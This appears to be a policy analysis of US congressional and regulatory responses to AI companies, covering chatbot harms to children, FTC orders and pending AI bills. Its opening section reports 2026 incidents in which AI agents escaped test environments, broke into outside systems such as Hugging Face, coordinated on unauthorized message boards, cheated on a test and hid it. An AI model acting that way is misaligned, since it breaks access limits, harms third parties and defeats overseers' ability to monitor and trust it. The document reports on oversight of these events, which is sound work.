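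Several companies had similar accidents within a short period in 2026, which makes it easier to see which of them Congress chose to question. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Meta and Google later disclosed or confirmed intrusions by their own models.

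*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) includes a transcript of a 4 June hearing with a witness from Google. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired it, said his committee had for months held "round tables, hearings and briefings with the leading AI laboratories". But investigators later found that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. Private briefings would have revealed this only if OpenAI had noticed it and chosen to mention it.

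On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. They asked OpenAI how it monitored agents during tests, and cited a report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests. They asked Anthropic what safety measures it had introduced since its own breaches.

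MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports that the Anthropic letter had 23 signatures and criticized the company for not releasing the relevant logs. On the same day, 19 members asked Speaker Johnson to arrange hearings with Altman and Amodei. OpenAI later handed over some of its logs, but Anthropic does not appear to have announced anything similar.

Hawley wrote only to OpenAI. His letter of 9 September drew heavily on an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) noted that METR had not established when OpenAI found out, and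 had mainly examined events from 7 to 13 July.

Ten House members from both parties later wrote that OpenAI said it had been unaware of the Hugging Face breach for roughly a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. That doesn't necessarily contradict Hawley, because OpenAI's staff could have seen agents breaking the rules of the test without knowing that the agents had also broken into another company. Only OpenAI's internal records could settle the matter, so Hawley was right to ask for documents as well as answers.

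Two more senators wrote to Altman that week. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that Blumenthal asked about reports that the agents had used public websites to coordinate. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to judge its models' risks. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responded to the senators by referring to the "detailed report" the company had already published, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*.

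Neither Anthropic nor Meta appears to have received a letter like Hawley's. OpenAI's prominence may be one reason, but its accident was also larger. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, about 700 took part in the attack, and agents spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the test.

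Disclosure may have mattered as much as size. OpenAI had let outside researchers assess the breach, and Hawley used their findings against it. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted details about the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. If OpenAI had admitted the breach but commissioned no assessment, he would have had much less to quote. If disclosure mainly brings a company more questions than its quieter rivals get, companies have a reason to say less about future accidents.

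Painter testified at a hearing that Hawley called on AI agent attacks, but no developer sent an executive. According to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) also lists as witnesses Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, the law professor Paul Ohm, and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos. Liu also quotes testimony from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

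The hearing took place the day before OpenAI's written answers were due, so senators could not question anyone about them. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking member, worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents had occurred, because many may never become public. Hawley used the session to promote a bill that would make developers liable for the damage their agents cause (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The hearing ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026).

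All the main developers did receive the same questions in one 2026 letter. House Democrats Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee asked the chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for a complete inventory of their models' attempts to get into outside systems. *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, gives the deadline as 2 October. The representatives cited an OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government health portal in June and said the company had not reported it promptly.

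Asking for an inventory is better than asking about one known breach, because each new disclosure makes a false or incomplete list easier to expose. But the three members belonged to the minority party, and none of the five companies appears to have published an answer.

The first publicly known subpoena to OpenAI over these incidents came from a state, California. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced at the end of September that he had served it as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A day after Altman did not attend Hawley's hearing, a company spokesperson said OpenAI looked forward to giving Bonta's office information, CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*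 reported. Bonta has announced no such subpoena to Anthropic, Meta or Google.

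## The 2025 inquiries into chatbots and children

At the May 2023 hearing, Jon Ossoff asked Altman how OpenAI was thinking about children who used its product. Altman gave the age rules that he later repeated to Durbin in writing, but added that people "get around those safeguards all the time", so OpenAI tried to make the product itself safe. Ossoff answered that companies whose revenue depends on screen time design their systems to hold everyone's attention, including children's. He advised Altman to get well ahead of the problem, warning that he, Blumenthal, Hawley and others would otherwise "look very harshly on the deployment of technology that harms children", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

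Altman said he couldn't agree more, and that OpenAI was not trying to get people to use its product more. He said the company was so short of chips to run its models that "the less people use our products, the better". This was a weak reassurance, because OpenAI could buy more chips.

Ossoff had left the Judiciary Committee by 2025, but Hawley and Blumenthal both attended the hearing that September where a father testified about his son's death and ChatGPT.

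### Questions for three companion apps

Companion chatbots are apps in which people talk at length with an invented character, who may act as a friend, a celebrity or a romantic partner. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the maker of one such app, Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.

On 2 April 2025 Padilla and Welch (2025) cited a 14-year-old's suicide in a letter to the chief executive of Chai, a smaller companion app. *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (2025), from Senator Welch's office, lists Character.AI and Replika as the other recipients. The senators asked what safety measures each company had introduced, when, and whether tests showed that they worked. They also asked about training data, how many safety staff each company had and when it had hired them, and the welfare of the workers who review disturbing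 material. The staffing question was the best of the four because a company can answer it with a few numbers and a vague reply is easy to spot.

The senators set no deadline. Character.AI said it took their concerns "very seriously" and was in contact with both offices, Futurism reported. None of the three companies appears to have published its answers.

In June, Cory Booker and three other Democrats wrote to Meta about chatbots that falsely claimed to be licensed therapists, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* (2025). Both letters attracted much less attention than a document leaked that August.

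### Meta's rules on "sensual" chats

Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with children* (2025) described an internal rules document that had permitted Meta's chatbots to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversations, invent medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters sent it questions earlier that month.

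The article came out on 14 August. The next day Hawley (2025) told Zuckerberg that his Judiciary subcommittee on crime would investigate. He wanted to learn who had approved the rules and how long they had been in effect. By 19 September, Meta was to produce:

- every draft and version of the document, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards";
- a list of the products it governed, with the manuals for enforcing it and the controls for protecting minors;
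- safety reviews and incident logs that mentioned minors, romantic role-play, self-harm or similar risks;
- drafts of what Meta had told users, regulators and Congress about minors' safety;
- records showing who had decided to change the rules, when and why.

Hawley also ordered Meta to preserve the relevant records, including messages on personal devices.

Hawley's request was much better than the ones OpenAI received in 2024. He knew the title of the document he wanted, so Meta could not satisfy him with a general description of its policies. The successive drafts would show when the passage on children was added and who had a chance to object. He also wrote on behalf of a subcommittee that had opened an investigation, so the law against false statements covered Meta's response more clearly than it had covered Kwon's.

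Meta told the press that its policies "prohibit content that sexualizes children", according to AFP's *Meta probed over AI chatbot talk with children* (2025). This may have been true after Meta removed the passages, but the company did not explain why staff had approved them. In a letter to Meta dated 19 August 2025, published by Schatz's office, senators said it was unclear what the revisions involved and whether they covered violent and false content for children.

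In a letter of 8 September, Markey (2025) demanded that Meta stop letting minors use its chatbots at all. He had first asked for this in 2023, and he told Zuckerberg, "You disregarded that request".

### The parents' hearing

On 16 September Hawley's subcommittee heard five witnesses under oath: three parents, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Hawley said he had asked Zuckerberg to attend or send a representative, and had also invited other companies. No company representative testified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

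In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) told senators that his 16-year-old son Adam took his own life in April after ChatGPT "spent months coaching him towards suicide". He said the chatbot had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in August, he and his wife Maria allege that the company's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but the conversations continued.

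Garcia testified that Sewell's chatbot had posed as a romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, it never told him that it was not human or that he should get help. The third parent, a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe, said her autistic son had downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's App Store rated it for ages 12 and up. He had begun to harm himself and was living in a treatment center under constant monitoring. She had limited his screen time, set up parental controls and kept him off social media.

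Doe also said that after she sued, Character.AI forced the case into arbitration, a private process outside the courts, based on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said the terms capped the company's liability at $100, and that the company then refused to take part in the arbitration. Character.AI told the news site Ars Technica that it had never claimed such a limit in her case.

The parents showed senators what a chatbot had written to a particular child, which no executive or former employee had done. Their evidence did not establish how often chatbots write such things, and they were suing the companies they accused. OpenAI later argued in court that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury may have to weigh those claims, but senators could learn from the conversations without deciding what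 caused his death.

Some claims made around the hearing were too strong. Hawley wrote in his September letters that more than 70% of American children were using AI chatbots. The figure resembles one from a Common Sense Media survey published in July, in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had used an AI companion at least once, but only about half said they used one regularly.

After the hearing, Chris Coons asked Torney in writing how the platforms hindered independent research. Torney answered in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney* (2025) that the companies' terms of service create "significant legal uncertainty" for outside testers. A researcher who poses as a 13-year-old to see what a chatbot will say may be breaking the terms. Congress could fix this by protecting researchers who test in good faith.

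Booker asked Raine what standards should decide when a chatbot provider has to halt a conversation. Raine replied that safety and mental health should guide those standards, not profit or engagement. OpenAI could have said much more, since it holds the data on which warnings its software catches and misses, but it received no questions for the record because it sent no witness.

### Fourteen requests to five companies

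Two days after the hearing, Hawley extended his inquiry to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, and sent Meta a second letter (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). The annex to his letter of 18 September 2025 contains 14 requests.

Several of the requests were for figures that nobody outside the companies has. Hawley wanted to know how many users under 18 were on each type of plan and how long they spent on the product on average, with daytime separated from the hours between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The answers would have tested the companies' claims that they do not try to keep people online. He also asked how often someone had registered with a birth date under 13 and then changed it to an older one within an hour. That request refers to "a user in the State", which suggests that his staff adapted it from a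 state investigator's questions.

Other requests were too broad. OpenAI could not identify "all instances" in which ChatGPT failed to block harmful content, because it would first have to detect every failure. Asking it to examine a random sample of the minors' conversations that its software had flagged would have been easier to meet and harder to refuse. The last request, for all documents related to the other 13, gave the company's lawyers an obvious reason to object.

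The table sets the main requests beside the Federal Trade Commission's orders, which the companies had to obey.

| Date | Request | Deadline | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | Padilla and Welch to Character.AI, Chai and Replika: four questions on safety | None | A statement from Character.AI that it was in contact with the senators |
| 15 August 2025 | Hawley to Meta: five sets of documents | 19 September | Apparently nothing |
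| 11 September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission to seven companies: written reports | 45 days after receipt | Nothing from the individual reports, which are confidential |
| 18 September 2025 | Hawley to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap: 14 requests | 17 October | Apparently nothing |
| 21 October 2025 | Padilla and Schiff to the Federal Trade Commission: a briefing | 31 October | Apparently nothing |

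The companies may have given Hawley's staff documents in private. In March 2026 Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained that Meta had not fully answered five letters from the previous year, which concerned whistleblowers, targeted advertising, virtual reality, China and research on teenagers. They did not list either of Hawley's letters about chatbots, perhaps because Meta had satisfied him or because the three chairs were treating that inquiry separately.

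Whistleblowers had given the three chairs a list of document titles, which let them request specific records without relying on the company to say what it had. The chairs asked for every record whose file name matched "or previously matched" the list, so that renaming a file would not hide it.

Hawley does not appear to have subpoenaed any of the chatbot records. He needed Durbin's agreement or a committee vote, and Durbin had sat beside him at the hearing and praised it. It seems very unlikely that Democrats would have blocked a subpoena.

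### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

On 11 September, five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report on their companion chatbots. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which it had also used for its 2024 orders on AI partnerships. A company that ignores such an order risks a court case and daily penalties.

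The commission asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. It also asked how they limit harm to children, handle users' data, and support their public claims that a chatbot is safe or suitable for minors, according to a law firm's summary, *AI chatbots face rising legal and legislative scrutiny* (2026). The companies' answers about those claims could support a case over deception.

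On the eve of the hearing, Tech Policy Press (2025) described the commission's inquiry as part of heightened scrutiny. The senators' letters may have encouraged the commission, as may the Reuters article, the Raine lawsuit and a letter from 44 state attorneys general. The inquiry also covered xAI, which Hawley did not write to and whose Grok app had offered a flirtatious animated companion since July.

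In October Schiff and Padilla (2025) asked the commission for a briefing on how its review would address the risks to children. They raised the cases of teenagers who abruptly stopped using a company's service after its systems had flagged them for self-harm. A company can search its records for such users, and following up might show how many had come to harm.

### Company changes and the events around them

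| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Family | Garcia sued Character.AI |
| December 2024 | Families, company | Doe and another Texas family sued Character.AI; days later it announced a separate model for users under 18 |
| 2 April 2025 | Congress | Padilla and Welch wrote to three companion apps |
| 14 August 2025 | Press, company | Reuters published Meta's rules; Meta had already removed the passages on children |
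| 15 August 2025 | Congress | Hawley opened his inquiry into Meta |
| 25 August 2025 | States | 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies |
| 26 August 2025 | Family, company | The Raines sued OpenAI, which said the same day that it would introduce parental controls |
| 29 August 2025 | Company | Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers |
| 11 September 2025 | Agency | The Federal Trade Commission sent its orders |
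| 16 September 2025 | Congress, company | The subcommittee heard the parents; hours earlier Altman announced age prediction |
| 29 September 2025 | Company | OpenAI launched parental controls |
| October 2025 | Company | Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters |
| 28 October 2025 | Congress | Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to bar minors from companion chatbots |
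| 29 October 2025 | Company | Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November |
| January 2026 | Companies | Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families; OpenAI began rolling out age prediction; Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters |

Meta removed the passages from its rules after questions from Reuters, not in response to Congress. Reuters' Pulitzer Prize citation praises its reporting on Meta's willingness to expose users, including children, to "scams and AI manipulation". The cause of the restrictions Meta announced on 29 August is less clear, because they came four to fifteen days after the article, Hawley's letter and the attorneys general's letter.

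OpenAI promised parental controls three weeks before the hearing, on the day the Raines sued. The hearing very probably determined when Altman announced age prediction. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he published the plan earlier on the day of the hearing, along with blackout hours that parents could set and restrictions on conversations about suicide. He had already told Bernie Moreno in May that OpenAI would apply stricter rules to children if it could be sure who they were.

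Character.AI made the biggest change, and it is the one for which Congress can most plausibly claim some of the credit. Ending open-ended chat removed an activity that many of the company's youngest users came for. Character.AI announced the change the day after the GUARD Act, which would have required something similar, was introduced. It could not have designed the change in one day, but Hawley had questioned the company in September, and it could expect a bill. The announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons. By "regulators", the company could have meant the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general as easily as senators. It was also facing several lawsuits, including one filed by another family on the day of the hearing, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

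Meta's suspension in January came shortly before New Mexico was due to try the company over child safety. 24tv.ua's *Марк Цукерберг виступав проти захисту дітей у ШІ-чатботах*, a Ukrainian article based on reports by Reuters and Engadget, describes documents obtained by the state's attorney general. According to one employee's message, staff had pushed for a parental control to turn off generative AI, but managers refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Other messages indicated that Zuckerberg did not want chatbots to have explicit conversations with children. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively.

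Hawley had asked Meta who made decisions like these, and the public learned part of the answer through New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. The state complained that Meta had refused to hand over all its internal chatbot records, according to Reportify's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. But the state could ask a judge to order Meta to produce them, and it had a trial date. By February 2026, senators were basing their questions on court filings. Schatz, Britt and colleagues (2026) sent Meta questions based on a newly unsealed brief, including whether it had ever halted research that linked its platforms to harm.

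### Why these inquiries went further than the 2024 letters

The 2024 letters to OpenAI were about employees' contracts and harm that models might do later, but in 2025 senators could name children who had died. Durbin said at the hearing that parents' stories brought a distant problem "close to home", and that child safety was one of the few issues on which the whole Judiciary Committee voted together. Hawley and Schatz, who disagree about most things, both wrote to Meta within a week of the Reuters article.

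Because of a leak, Hawley could ask Meta for a document by name, whereas Warren and Trahan had to ask OpenAI for a flowchart to find out how it approved its models. Unlike any of the 2024 senders, Hawley also wrote as a subcommittee chair and could hold a hearing when he liked.

Yet Kwon's reply to the 2024 letters was the better public answer. None of the five companies appears to have published a reply to Hawley's 14 requests. They had more to lose by replying, because families were suing several of them and could have used a careless sentence in court. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI all told NPR that they were working to make their chatbots safer, but gave no date.

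### Age checks, speech and parents' alerts

The witnesses in September called for safety tests and a way to determine users' ages. Any rule that treats minors differently requires companies to check adults' ages too, because they can't otherwise tell which users are minors. Asking everyone for identification would end anonymous use of a product to which people confide illnesses and affairs, and would create collections of documents worth stealing. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked a contractor may have taken images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which many had submitted to prove their age.

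OpenAI's answer was to estimate age from how people use ChatGPT and ask for proof only when the estimate is wrong or uncertain. Altman acknowledged that this compromised adults' privacy but thought it worthwhile. The estimates can still be wrong. If a system wrongly classed 2% of 500 million adults as children, ten million of them would get the restricted version until they proved their age. Alternatively, a phone's operating system or an independent service could check age once and tell each app only whether the user is over 18. That is better for privacy, though someone still has to check.

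Laws that keep minors away from chatbots also face a constitutional objection. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because children have free-speech rights too. In June 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages, but most conversations with companion chatbots are not pornographic, so that ruling is of limited help to lawmakers. A ban on sexual role-play with minors would be much easier to defend in court than a ban on minors using companion chatbots at all.

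Supporters of regulation reply that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Garcia's case declined to rule at that early stage that it was protected, and because the case later settled, no appeals court will decide the question there. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a platform that lets users post troubling content differs from one that produces it. Her distinction weakens the companies' case for protection under Section 230, which covers what other people post. It doesn't settle the free-speech question, since a publisher's own words are usually protected.

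Garcia testified that Character.AI had no way to notify an adult when Sewell talked about suicide, and a parental alert might have given her a chance to act. But some teenagers are in danger from a parent, and a child who expects the app to report her may stop confiding in it or switch to one that doesn't. OpenAI has trained staff review possible signs of serious distress before it alerts a parent, which should reduce false alarms. The reviewers see what the teenager typed but may know nothing about the home. Companies could instead let teenagers name another trusted adult in advance, and contact emergency services if the danger is immediate and nobody can be reached.

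## What became law

Hawley sponsored or cosponsored all five bills that grew most directly out of these inquiries. None appears to have become law by the start of December 2026. As of August, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's list of selected AI bills, listed only one as enacted, the Take It Down Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent.

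After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee that handles the subject, and that committee's chair decides whether it gets a vote. A bill that clears committee stays on the Senate's calendar until the majority leader brings it up. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. A senator can also ask to pass a bill at once by unanimous consent, but one objection defeats the request. The House then has to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so those from 2025–26 will lapse on 3 January 2027 and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

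| Proposal | Lead senators | Introduced | Committee | Furthest point known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework | Blumenthal, Hawley | Outline only, September 2023 | None | Never became a bill |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | 14 June 2023 | Commerce | One senator blocked it on the floor, December 2023; died in January 2025 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Grassley | 15 May 2025 | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | No committee vote by July 2026 |
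| AI LEAD Act | Durbin, Hawley | 29 September 2025 | Judiciary | No committee vote known |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | 29 September 2025 | Commerce | Sponsors still asking for a vote in September 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | 28 October 2025 | Judiciary | On the Senate calendar since 11 May 2026 |

### From a licensing outline to a testing bill

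In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page outline for regulating AI. Developers would have to register with an independent oversight body if they made sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. The body could audit companies that applied for licenses. Altman had endorsed such an agency under oath on 16 May, and the outline added a right to sue. The senators never introduced the outline as a bill, perhaps because a statute would have had to define how sophisticated a model must be to require registration.

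Their bill on Section 230 was much shorter and came first. It would have removed the law's protection from claims involving a company's use or provision of generative AI. Blumenthal credited the bill to the witnesses at the hearings. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected and argued that it could hold back American AI. The bill expired at the end of that Congress, so OpenAI could still invoke Section 230 against the Raine family in 2025.

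In 2023, Graham asked Altman whether someone harmed by an AI tool can sue its maker. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, letting people sue over a defective design or a missing warning, as they can with a car. Durbin and Hawley introduced it 13 days after the parents testified in September 2025. Given the timing, the hearing probably influenced the bill, though Hawley had been calling for a right to sue since 2023.

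On the same day, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the closest thing to a successor to their licensing outline, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would have the Secretary of Energy run a testing program for advanced AI. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, any developer above a set amount of training compute would have to submit its models for government testing before they went on the market. The bill sets that amount at 10^26 operations, several times the usual estimates for GPT-4. A developer that skipped the program could not deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Because the condition for release is taking part, a developer whose model did badly would not automatically be barred from selling it, though it could have been under the licensing that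 Altman proposed in 2023.

The Senate sent the testing bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs. Neither sponsor sits on the committee. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the sponsors wrote to congressional leaders a year later to press for a vote. They argued that the summer's attacks by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

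### The whistleblower bill and the committee it went to

Senator Chuck Grassley's bill has the best-documented connection to the earlier inquiries. His office cites his 2024 letter to OpenAI about its employment contracts as background, and the bill addresses the former insiders' complaints from that September. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids it. It would also cover security lapses that could let a foreign entity steal the technology, similar to those Saunders had described at OpenAI. Employment contracts could not waive these rights.

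An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department took longer than 180 days. The remedies include getting the job back and double the lost pay. These protections would apply to a safety researcher fired for writing to the Senate, and a company could not rewrite them as OpenAI can rewrite its October 2024 policy on raising concerns.

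The Senate referred the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions because the bill is about employment. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, so he could hold hearings on AI whistleblowers but could not schedule a vote on his own bill. Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chaired the labor committee, could schedule one. Later in 2025, the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and 20 other groups wrote to Cassidy to support the bill.

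The supporters seem to have had little success inside Cassidy's committee. A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists one cosponsor among the committee's 23 members, Hawley, who also sits on Judiciary. Three of the other cosponsors, Coons, Blackburn and Klobuchar, are Judiciary members too, so Grassley had recruited mostly from Judiciary, which didn't have the bill. No Democrat on Cassidy's committee had cosponsored it, although Democrats had written two of the three 2024 letters about OpenAI's contracts. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed the bill still in committee, with no hearing or vote linked to it.

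Grassley's AI bill is a year and a half old and has not had a vote. The referral doesn't fully explain the delay, because an earlier Grassley bill went through Judiciary, which handles antitrust, and still took years to pass. That bill protects employees who report price-fixing and, like the AI bill, relies on complaints to the Department of Labor. The Senate first passed a version in 2013, but the House took seven years to agree, and Donald Trump signed it in December 2020. A House version of the AI bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, hasn't become law either.

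### A unanimous vote, then the calendar

The GUARD Act avoided this problem because the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, where both its sponsors sit. The committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the vote. The bill would bar companion chatbots for minors and make companies criminally liable if their chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. Every chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human and has no professional credentials.

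This is one of the clearest examples of a hearing's contribution to a bill. K-12 Dive reported that Hawley spoke of Sewell Setzer's death while the committee was considering the bill, seven months after Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, testified to his subcommittee. However, Garcia's lawsuit had already made the case famous, and Hawley might have cited it without her testimony.

Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, wrote in August that the bill had been on the Senate calendar since 11 May. No floor vote since then is publicly known. Hinduja, who studies how young people use chatbots, supports the disclosure rules and the liability for sexual conversations. He objects to the definition of a companion because it does not distinguish an app that acts as a teenager's girlfriend from an assistant that checks homework. Adults would have to prove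 their age to use anything the definition covers. Civil liberties groups also thought the language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

The House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, on 29 June 2026. Its chatbot provisions require companies to tell minors that they are talking to an AI and that it is not a licensed professional, but the bill doesn't ban companions. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act, by Cruz and Brian Schatz, which relies on parental controls and privacy protections (Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026)). Members of Congress agree almost unanimously that chatbots endanger children, but they have proposed three different remedies. The history of an older bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, suggests that the two chambers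 may struggle to agree on one. That bill passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024 and stalled in the House. When the House passed its own version in 2026, Blackburn called it "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it.

### Two federal measures with legal force

For fifteen months, the federal government used an existing law to make frontier developers report on their models. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. Any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department how it protected the model from theft and what its safety tests had found. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Willfully refusing to comply with the act can bring a fine and up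 to a year in prison.

Altman had told Ossoff five months earlier that a compute threshold was the easiest way to decide which models to regulate, and the executive order used one. But the companies had already promised the White House that they would test models and share information about risks, and the order extended that work. The hearing may have helped make a compute threshold more acceptable, but there is no good evidence that it influenced the order in any other way.

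The reports went to the government and the public never saw them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The next month, xAI's Grok 3 became the first released model that outside researchers estimated to have passed 10^26 operations.

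Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule, which took effect a year after the signing. The law does not require developers whose models make such images to test the models or disclose anything about them.

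The hearings with AI executives had almost nothing to do with this law. Cruz and Klobuchar wrote the bill after teenage girls found that classmates had made fake nude pictures of them, and Cruz held a hearing in Dallas in June 2024 where victims spoke. Both chambers had passed it, the House by 409–2, before Altman testified to Cruz's committee in May 2025. The bill had three advantages that no other measure in this section combined: a narrow target, support from large platforms including Meta, and a president who wanted to sign it and whose wife had campaigned for it. Durbin's related bill, which would let victims sue the people who make such images, passed the Senate in January 2026 but had gone no further when Steptoe updated its list in August.

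### The attempts to override state law

Congress came closest to acting on AI regulation in mid-2025, when it nearly blocked state AI laws. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban to tie it to federal broadband money. Blackburn negotiated a shorter version with him, then abandoned it and moved to strike the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Cruz voted for removal, and Thom Tillis cast the only vote against.

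The margin overstates how much senators agreed. They were voting on a blunt ban inside a budget bill, after its main Republican critic had refused to compromise. Many of them still wanted one national standard, and supporters of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, tried and failed that autumn to put it in the annual defense bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that some state laws already conflict with federal regulation. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued throughout that neither the president nor the commission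 can cancel a state's law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). A bill to repeal the executive order had five Democratic cosponsors and no Republican ones, according to AIP's *GUARDRAILS Act*.

The most serious legislative attempt came from the House. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, who had questioned OpenAI by letter with Warren two years before, proposed a framework that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The FRONTIER Act, which followed on 23 July, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organizations to assess these developers.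 The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that defied the order would face civil or criminal penalties.

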